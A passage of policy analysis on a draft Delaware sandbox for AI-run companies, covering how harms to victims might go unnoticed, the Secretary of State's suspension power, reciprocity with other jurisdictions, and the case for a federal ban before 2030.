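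Victims might get little public attention. An AIC's customers during the test would all be organisations, whose losses attract less sympathy than a family's. Participants would have to report harmful incidents to the Secretary of State, but the public would have no right to see those reports. Lawsuits would usually be public, though, and a serious injury to a bystander would make the news. The Secretary could immediately suspend a single company for harming the state's interests. That power would protect the public, and it would also let officials keep the programme going by suspending one offender.

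Other governments could decide the outcome before 2030. The draft lets the sandbox committee make agreements with regulators elsewhere so that participants could operate in other states or countries and Delaware could recognise companies authorised there. AI-run companies could spread this way without another vote in Delaware. A second state might also offer a permanent version with a lower capital minimum. Opponents of repeal would then argue to Delaware's legislators that ending the test would send its companies, and their fees, to a rival. A federal ban would remove that argument and would be easiest to pass while few people owned an AI-run company.
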